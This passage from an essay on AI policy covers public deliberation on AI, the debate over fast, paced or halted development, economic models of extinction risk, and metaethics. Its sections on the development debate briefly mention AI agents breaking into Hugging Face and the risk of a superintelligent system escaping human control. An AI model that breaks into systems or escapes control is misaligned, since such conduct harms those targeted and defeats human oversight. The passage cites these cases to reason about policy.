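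Some AI safety advocates have argued for bluntness. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023) accused others in the field of hiding how worried they were in order to seem reasonable. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urged people who work on AI policy to state their real fears plainly. His evidence that this works better isn't strong, because it came largely from his own experience.

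Better evidence comes from experiments with 5,780 people, in which Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was put in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments covered topics such as unemployment figures, not global catastrophe, but they suggest that Schneider's dilemma may be less severe than he thought.

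The case for honesty seems stronger, mostly for practical reasons. An AI company that people distrust can still sell them a useful product, but an advocate whom people distrust has nothing else to offer. Manipulation also threatens the consent on which democratic government depends, as *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses. Voters who backed a law because they misunderstood its purpose arguably did not consent to it.

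### How a deliberative poll works

Public deliberation is an attempt to change people's views fairly, or at least to find out how they would change. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them briefing materials that people on different sides have checked for balance. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, put questions to experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the same survey again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). In online versions, software moderates discussions in rooms of about five to 12 people (*Beyond Polarization*, 2026).

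Good deliberative polls also have a control group, which answers the surveys but doesn't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule on AI rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group. News or advertising could explain the five points that both groups gained, so deliberation accounts for only about ten of the participants' 15 points.

The changes can be large. In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing national policy. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%.

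A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations instead of only answering a survey. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then hold a lottery among those who accept. The lottery is adjusted so that members match the population in age, gender and social class, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). For a British assembly on climate change in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, about 1,750 people responded, and 110 got places. People who accept are probably unusually interested in politics, and matching them by age can't correct for that. The British organisers also made sure that members were about as worried about climate change as the whole country, and an assembly on AI could do the same for concern about AI.

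Deliberation raises little concern under most accounts of manipulation. Participants know what the organisers are doing, and the organisers can publish everything without weakening the effect. Social pressure is a bigger worry, since people may go along with a confident neighbour, but a private survey at the end lets them disagree without social consequences.

A deliberative poll, though, measures what *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls a hypothetical will, the one the public would have if it were better informed and had talked the matter over. This is not actual public opinion, because the views of people who didn't take part haven't changed.

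### What deliberating on AI has done to opinion

The largest of the recent deliberative polls on AI was about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with a control group of 1,108. Chatbot users and non-users held more similar views after deliberating, which suggests that some of the disagreement between them comes from unfamiliarity rather than from deeper values.

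In October 2025, Stanford researchers held a poll on Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports samples of 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado group is too small to represent the state, since a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

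A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. They favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance. But they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completed it, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The announcement doesn't give the size of any shift in opinion or a comparison with a control group, so it is weak evidence that deliberation made people friendlier to AI agents.

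Some supporters of deliberation hope it will make people more willing to accept AI. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that involving the public in decisions about AI would ease anxiety and "boost adoption". That might happen, but organisers can't count on it. In Britain's debate on genetically modified crops, the people who studied the subject for two weeks became more worried about the risks. A company that ran deliberations only as long as they increased sales would be using them as advertising.

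Chatbots might eventually do some of this work more cheaply. In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, 4,088 people discussed 65 policy proposals with six chatbots, and their views tended to move in the same direction as those of people in deliberative polls. That is reassuring about the direction in which ordinary chatbots shift opinion, but it doesn't show that they persuade people fairly, because a false claim can also lead someone to the conclusion a well-informed person would reach.

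### Who chooses the questions

Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a forum on AI agents. Its guiding questions, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants could ask for safeguards, but the guiding questions didn't include whether companies should build more capable agents at all. Universities and non-profit groups vetted the briefing materials, which helps keep the answers fair but doesn't make up for questions that were left out.

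This serious objection applies well beyond one forum. *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, documents that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also commissioned deliberative projects. The Colorado poll had no such corporate agenda, but it left out generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, because it followed the state's law.

Somebody has to choose the questions, but organisers with a stake in the result can rule out the answers they would most dislike. A fair agenda on AI agents would have included at least one option that the companies opposed, such as a delay. Letting an independent body set the questions would help, and so would letting participants add their own. Citizens' assemblies have an advantage here because their members write the recommendations, although the organisers still decide the topic and invite the experts.

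### Whether anyone has to listen

Governments and companies can usually ignore the results of public deliberation. After a three-month process on democracy, AI and social media, about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. The convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

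AI companies have a similar record. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who points out that Anthropic drew on about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to write principles for a test model. But the company wrote its January 2026 "constitution" for Claude with a small internal team and some outside experts. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

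Landemore wants AI companies to consult hundreds of millions of users through their chatbots, then hold online deliberations, and finally support citizens' assemblies around the world. This would reach far more people than any existing forum. But because the companies would host the first stage, the problem of who chooses the questions would get worse unless outsiders chose them.

Deliberation has sometimes decided a dispute. In 2017 South Korea's government paused work on two half-built nuclear reactors and promised to respect the verdict of a citizens' panel. At the start, 36.6% of the panel's 471 members wanted to finish the reactors and about as many were undecided. At the end, when they had to choose, 59.5% wanted to finish them. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government resumed construction, even though President Moon had campaigned against nuclear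 power.

Ireland let the whole electorate decide. A citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban in 2018. But in 2024, after another assembly had called for changes to the constitution's wording on women and the family, voters heavily rejected the government's proposals. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the vote wasn't a direct test of its recommendations. Still, a hundred people can change their minds over several weekends without the rest of the country changing theirs. If a government made the verdict of a citizens' assembly on AI binding, it would impose the views of a few well-informed people on a public that hadn't heard the arguments. If it held a referendum instead, that public could reject the verdict.

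## What the choice between fast, paced and halted development turns on

A citizens' assembly or referendum on how fast AI should develop would have at least four options: develop AI as quickly as possible, treat it like earlier technologies, slow the development of the most advanced systems, or ban superintelligence. Supporters of these options disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and partly about values, such as how much risk a cure for cancer would justify. Evidence about AI can settle only the disagreements about facts.

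### Four proposed paths

People who want fast development, such as Barnett and colleagues, hope that AI will help people live longer. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, so if advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, even a short delay would mean many avoidable deaths. President Trump objects to a slowdown on more commercial grounds. He warned that strong regulation would drive the leading AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But haste could kill more people than it saves, and if a superintelligent system escaped human control, everyone might die.

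The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They think people can control AI with familiar methods such as audits and monitoring, and that society should prepare to withstand many kinds of harm instead of restricting who may build AI. They argue that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. The comparison with electricity explains well why hospitals and law firms change slowly, but some dangers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, don't depend on anyone adopting AI. AI companies have also been quick to use AI in their own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that this help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast,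 according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Pacing means slowing the most advanced AI without stopping it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), though not necessarily to slow development yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to prepare early, because by the time they need to slow down it will be too late to learn how.

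Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to start slowing down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argues that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. The government could block models it judged unsafe.

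Critics think this is far too little. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days for itself, though it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. If so, government tests might mostly give dangerous work a "stamp of approval", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

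Those who want a halt would avoid this problem by not building the most dangerous systems. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, no benefit could justify building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that could handle it. A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

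A ban has to define what it covers, though. Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", and a court might struggle to apply those words to a system that beats people at most tasks but fails oddly at others. Enforcement is the bigger difficulty. Development may move to countries that don't join, and even a ban that every country joins would need inspectors with sweeping powers. Bostrom worries that these powers could push the world towards totalitarianism or make a temporary ban permanent.

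### Disagreements about facts

Supporters of different paths often want similar things. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so Amodei already knows that delay leads to deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). If he means it, he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares largely about how dangerous AI is.

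Amodei and his critics also disagree about how much a delay would achieve. Amodei thinks a delay of one or two years could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping the safety researchers. Neither can prove his estimate, since nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe.

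Rivals' behavior is just as uncertain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But if each does better by racing whatever the others do, they will all race, and a promise to slow down is worth little unless someone can check it and punish cheating. If the companies would willingly slow down as long as the others did, inspections might be enough without punishment.

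Anthropic's behaviour fits this account, since it recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but takes 14 days when acting alone. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI has a less charitable explanation. He points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models, and concludes that Anthropic wants to race with as little oversight as possible.

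Lifland and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between the US and China. Lifland wants the US to pause first to show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking some cooperation on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

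In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suggests asking Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone, including China. If he would, his real objection is that such a pause is unachievable, and better ways of verifying a treaty might change his mind. If he wouldn't, the argument about China isn't decisive for him, and his opposition must rest on his belief that people can build AI safely or on how much he values getting its benefits soon.

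### The same facts with two values of wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones shows how much values can matter. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to use advanced AI before stopping. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Another year is worthwhile if the extra growth is worth more than the lives it endangers. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should then continue as long as

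1% × *v* < 10%,

which means until *v* reaches 10. Americans consume about $40,000 each per year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is now about 6 and society should start using the AI. But *v* rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying. When to stop depends on how fast it rises.

Suppose first that every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, which economists call logarithmic utility. Then

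*v* = 6 + ln *c*,

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. For *v* to reach 10, ln *c* must be 4, so people must become about 55 times richer. At 10% a year, compounding continuously, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years of this risk is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The best choice therefore involves a one-in-three chance of extinction.

Now suppose that each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before. This corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 2, and gives

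*v* = 7*c* − 1.

This reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, so people need to become only 57% richer. Society should stop after about 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

The AI is equally useful and dangerous in both cases, which differ only in how much people value extra wealth. With a relative risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would make life just a sixth better than it is now, so it isn't worth much risk of extinction. Economists can study how much happier money makes people, but they can't discover by experiment how much extra happiness would justify a given chance of extinction.

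The size of the risk matters just as much as how people value wealth. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, society should continue only until *v* reached 5, and since *v* is already 6, it should never start, however it values wealth. People with either view of wealth would agree to halt if the risk were above about 1.7% a year. Jones admits that his figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so they illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the risk and can't be used to decide what to do.

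### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction. Society either continues with 2% growth or adopts AI and faces that risk immediately. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
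| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For cautious people, living twice as long justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Someone who already has plenty of money gains little from more of it, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. The case for hurrying therefore depends a great deal on whether AI would cure ageing or mainly make people richer.

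The models leave out much of the real dispute. In them, a single planner makes the decision, so there are no rivals. AI either succeeds or kills everyone, and never leaves people alive but powerless. Nobody can spend money to make AI safer, though Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has reduced the risk. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

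Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would disagree, because humanity can recover from losing a tenth of its population but not from extinction. Anyone who disagrees would accept less risk than the table shows.

### The best delay for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper is about when to launch superintelligence, and considers only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, Bostrom calculates, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone would then lengthen the average life as long as

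(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The startling first figure comes almost entirely from the assumption about rejuvenation.

Waiting is often better than launching at once, because safety research continues in the meantime. The delays below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, maximize people's expected years of life.

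| Yearly reduction in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a 20% risk to 18%. In that case, a person who waits a year has about a 97.5% chance of living to see the launch and an 82% chance of surviving it. The combined chance is about 80%, the same as for an immediate launch. Waiting a full year therefore gains almost nothing, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 50% to about 54%, so it is worth waiting longer.

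What people value can also reverse these answers. If the risk is 50% and never falls, the best choice in the table is to launch immediately. But if people care 3% less about each year of life than the one before, the best choice is never to launch, because the extra centuries no longer count enough to justify the risk.

Bostrom summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers can learn most about safety at that stage because they have the actual system to study. Amodei gives a similar reason for slowing down now and not in 2023. A pause that comes too early could backfire if people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. A pause that exempts national security could move the work into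 military laboratories.

Häggström sees the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a little harsh on Bostrom, who recommends a late pause, explicitly sets aside future generations, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The calculation is still a poor guide to what living people want. It favours a 90% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life, because that averages 140 years instead of 40. Many parents would refuse, since they want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue. Bostrom also tests a version in which later years of life count for less, which makes the best delays somewhat longer, but this doesn't account for parents' concern for their children and humanity.

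### Future people, equality and liberty

Including future generations can change the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live if humanity settled other galaxies. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His two papers are consistent because they answer the question for different groups of people.

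Caring about the future can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's second model, giving more weight to the future reduces the risk worth taking for infinite wealth, because there is more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. Longer lives would benefit every later generation, and with births unchanged there would be more people alive at any time. This conclusion holds only if we add up everyone's wellbeing, so that a world with twice as many equally happy people counts as twice as good.

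Equality may favour speed, but only if the benefits of AI would reach the people who are worst off. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra income would improve their lives more. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about old or ill people, who may not live to see a later launch. If society gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, its best launch date comes sooner. But if AI mostly enriched its owners, poor people would face the danger and gain little, and an egalitarian might well prefer to wait until a government had guaranteed everyone a share.

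Supporters of liberty also have reasons to worry about both fast development and a halt. Banning research into algorithms would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and enforcing a ban on chips could require intrusive inspections. However, a company that builds superintelligence exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. Which violates liberty more depends partly on the factual question of how large the danger is.

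### Best for one goal, better for several

In Jones's first model, different goals can also lead to very different best paths. Each path's score is how good life would be multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it. For someone with logarithmic utility, 40 years of AI growth scores about 12% higher than never using the AI. For someone with a relative risk aversion of 2, those 40 years score 22% lower than never using it, and the best choice is 4.5 years, which scores only 1.4% higher. These two people could agree on every fact about AI and still prefer different paths, and neither would be mistaken unless one set of values is correct for everybody.

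They do agree that 4.5 years is better than none, since it also scores about 3% higher for the person who would prefer 40. People who want different paths can therefore sometimes agree on an improvement. Häggström wants the car to stop, but he would presumably prefer 50 km/h to 90, unless slowing down convinced the driver that it was safe to keep going, as Westover and Sheffield fear.

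## Whether the best path depends on whose values are used

Philosophers have never settled whether one set of values is correct for everyone. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Another 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, which denies this.

### Realism and its rivals

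If realism is true, everyone could agree on a path and still be wrong. But realists needn't believe that a single path is right for all times and places. Two paths might be equally good, and a poor country might have better reasons to hurry than a rich one.

Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a culture, a person or a set of values. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared morality to motion. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask whether the passenger is *really* moving. On this view, fast AI development could be right relative to one moral framework and wrong relative to another, and no further fact would settle which framework to use.

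In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman suggested that moral frameworks are something like tacit bargains. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to refuse to help them. Harman thought this was because everyone gains from a rule against harm, while the rich and strong would gain little from a strict duty to help others and so agree only to a weaker one. If he was right, AI could change the bargain. Owners of AI who no longer needed anyone's labour would have less reason to accept duties towards everyone else, and society might end up with a morality that requires very little of them.

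Other anti-realists go further. J. L. Mackie thought that people use moral claims to describe objective facts, and that these claims are false because no such facts exist. "The right path" would then be like "the path the gods prefer" in a world without gods. Expressivists think that people who call a path right are expressing support for it rather than describing it. Someone who holds either view can still care about AI and campaign for a ban.

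Constructivists think there are truths about what people should do, but that these truths depend on people's own values or reasoning. Sharon Street thinks people have reason to do whatever follows from their values together with the non-moral facts. They can therefore be wrong about which path is best for them, because they may misjudge the facts or fail to notice that two of their values conflict. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything else would have reason to torture them. On her view, people share a best path only as far as their values happen to overlap. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks that anyone who acts for reasons at all is committed to valuing other people. If she is right, everyone has reason to reject some paths.

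### Relativism does not mean that anything goes

Even if relativism is true, some paths would be bad under almost any moral framework that people hold. A path likely to lead to an accident that kills everyone is one example, because hardly anybody wants that. In Jones's model, people with very different views of wealth would all refuse AI if it were dangerous enough.

A path can also rest on a false belief. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles because they thought the Soviet Union was ahead, but the United States was ahead. If a government sped up AI development because of a similar mistake about China, it would be choosing badly by its own standards, so a relativist could criticize the choice.

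Relativism doesn't require tolerance either. Bernard Williams pointed out a contradiction in the popular argument that since right and wrong are relative, nobody should interfere with another society's values. The conclusion is meant to apply to everyone, but if right and wrong are relative, no moral rule does. A relativist can therefore oppose a company's plans as strongly as a realist can. But a relativist can't claim that the company's leaders are mistaken if they are consistent and well informed and simply care about different things.

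### Disagreement, and Parfit's reply

The most familiar argument for anti-realism, including relativism, is that moral disagreement never seems to end. Geologists once disagreed about the age of the Earth, but evidence led them to agree. Mackie thought moral disagreement was different, because people's moral beliefs mostly follow from how they live. He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than the other way round. If so, their approval is poor evidence of a moral fact.

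Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) gives the most ambitious reply. Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions (Kant's ethics, the view that morality is a kind of agreement, and the view that the best rules are those with the best consequences) support the same principles. Their defenders, he wrote, were "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He predicted that people would reach similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences such as self-interest. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to defend the belief that anyone can recognise moral truths.

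Nobody has ever reasoned in such conditions, so the prediction is hard to test. Its defenders might also treat disagreement itself as proof that somebody's thinking is distorted, which would make the prediction impossible to refute. Even if everyone did agree, the cause might be shared human nature rather than moral truth.

Parfit's case is probably weakest on the questions that matter most for AI. In the 1980s he looked for "Theory X", a satisfactory account of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. He never found it, and no theory has gained general acceptance since. Yet how much extinction risk society should accept depends heavily on how much it matters that future people exist.

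### Why a near-best future may be a small target

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very few of the futures humanity could reach would be nearly as good as the best of them. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and MacAskill co-founded the effective altruism movement.

They measure value with gambles. Extinction scores 0, and a future about as good as humanity could realistically achieve scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it scores above 0.9.

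Moorhouse and MacAskill describe ways in which a world that many people would readily call good could be badly flawed without its inhabitants noticing. Their "common-sense utopia" is rich and free, with a hundred billion happy people, no war and very little animal suffering. But its inhabitants might own digital minds that deserve rights, or its population might stay small when a much larger one would have been far better. Often there is no safe choice. Denying digital minds the vote could be a grave injustice, but giving it to them could end human control of society, since digital minds might soon outnumber people.

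To show why one mistake could matter so much, they use a toy model. Five independent factors each get a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the five scores multiplied together. The average factor scores 0.5, but the average future scores only

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and fewer than one in a thousand scores above 0.5. A future that does well on nearly everything can still score badly. In an example from a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, six factors average 0.78 but multiply to 0.02 because one of them is 0.03.

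This result depends on multiplying the five factors. If the value of a future were their average instead, half of all futures would score above 0.5. Multiplication makes sense for some goods, since wealth is worth little to someone in constant agony, but less sense for others, since a society with no great art could still be full of happy families. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below zero.

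### Which moral views make the target small

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts few futures as mostly great and "easygoing" if it counts many. Which kind a view is depends largely on whether it sets a ceiling on how good things can get.

| How the view counts value | What a mostly great future requires |
|---|---|
| No ceiling, and twice the resources can do twice the good | Most of the reachable galaxies, put to very nearly the best use |
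| A ceiling on the value of the whole universe | Much the same |
| A low ceiling on what humanity adds, counting good and bad separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| A low ceiling on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad from good | Much less, since good can make up for bad |

On the first view, a wonderful civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On the second view, the fraction is nearly the same, because humanity's contribution to the universe is probably too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the ceiling. On the third, a civilisation spread across every reachable star would fall short if it devoted even one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad.

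Only the fourth view is easygoing, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of happiness that exactly cancel out a million galaxies of misery, making it no better than extinction. On this view, adding one happy solar system would make that future mostly great.

That result is strange, but so is the first view's ranking of a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay on LessWrong, admits that the common-sense utopia intuitively seems much better than even a 10% chance of the best future, but concludes that this intuition is mistaken. A reader could just as reasonably conclude that the moral view is mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a gamble can have higher value in their sense and still be wrong to take, for example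 because it risks other people's lives.

The argument also covers only people who can rank every pair of futures and put consistent numbers on them. *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, acknowledges in a footnote that most people probably can't. The same footnote describes someone who thinks a future is about as good as it gets if their family and friends live well and nothing terrible happens. That person is easygoing, and many different paths could be nearly ideal for them. If most of the public is like this, the small target is mainly a problem for people with unusually demanding values, unless those values happen to be correct.

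### Would reflection bring people together?

Humanity might still hit a small target if nearly everyone came to agree on where it was. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that people with power would eventually reach the correct moral view and want to act on it, even if nothing goes badly wrong first.

Their first reason is that much of today's agreement is about means rather than ends. Nearly everyone values health, money and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying desires matters can both support a new hospital. With very advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in permanent bliss that have hardly any desires, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

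People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement reached this way might not last once the pressure is gone.

Most people have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. The walkers are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If each step is random, the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the time they walk, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart.

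But a random walk assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place, and realists and anti-realists disagree about whether anything does. If each round of reflection also moved everyone a tenth of the way towards one particular view, the distance between two people would stop growing at roughly the distance a purely random walk reaches after five rounds. The comparison illustrates well how people could drift apart, but it gives no independent reason to think that they will.

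History doesn't clearly show such a pull either. Many societies have abandoned slavery and given women more rights, but modern people would naturally see the trends that produced their own values as progress towards a shared answer. Different winners in past wars might have left the world with different values, and liberal values may have spread partly because they suit industrial economies, which AI could replace. Oppressed groups also won many of these changes by campaigning for themselves, which neither chickens nor digital minds trained never to complain could do.

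### Doubts under both realism and anti-realism

The main argument in Forethought's essay is that neither realism nor anti-realism gives much reason to expect the necessary agreement. If realism is true, there is a moral truth for people to agree on, but it may be very strange and demanding. People could learn it and ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If moral beliefs do motivate people strongly, people might avoid learning the truth for that reason.

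If anti-realism is true, people can stay closer to what they already care about, but they have less reason to converge on the same values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both conclude that the goal is as much happiness as possible. Advanced technology could create a vast range of experiences, and the two would still have to agree on which count as the happiest, with no fact to settle it. They may also disagree about how to reflect, such as whether to trust a strong intuition or a simple theory when the two conflict.

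Better advice from AI might not solve this. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers the same way. Great wealth might not help much either. People who can buy everything they want for themselves could spend the rest on doing good, but by the essay's rough estimate, billionaires currently give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn in a year.

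Despite these doubts, the work made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in the new essay first raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. The estimate rose mainly because a minority with good values might get much of what it wants by trading with everyone else. His "big caveat" is that this leaves aside futures with suffering on an enormous scale.

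The estimate is an average over possible futures, so it could reflect a small chance of a superb future and a large chance of one with almost no value by comparison. Even so, Moorhouse points out in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value might be far better than the world today. The estimate is also an informed guess. A few arguments raised it at least fivefold, so a few more might move it just as far.

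### Objections to aiming for the best future

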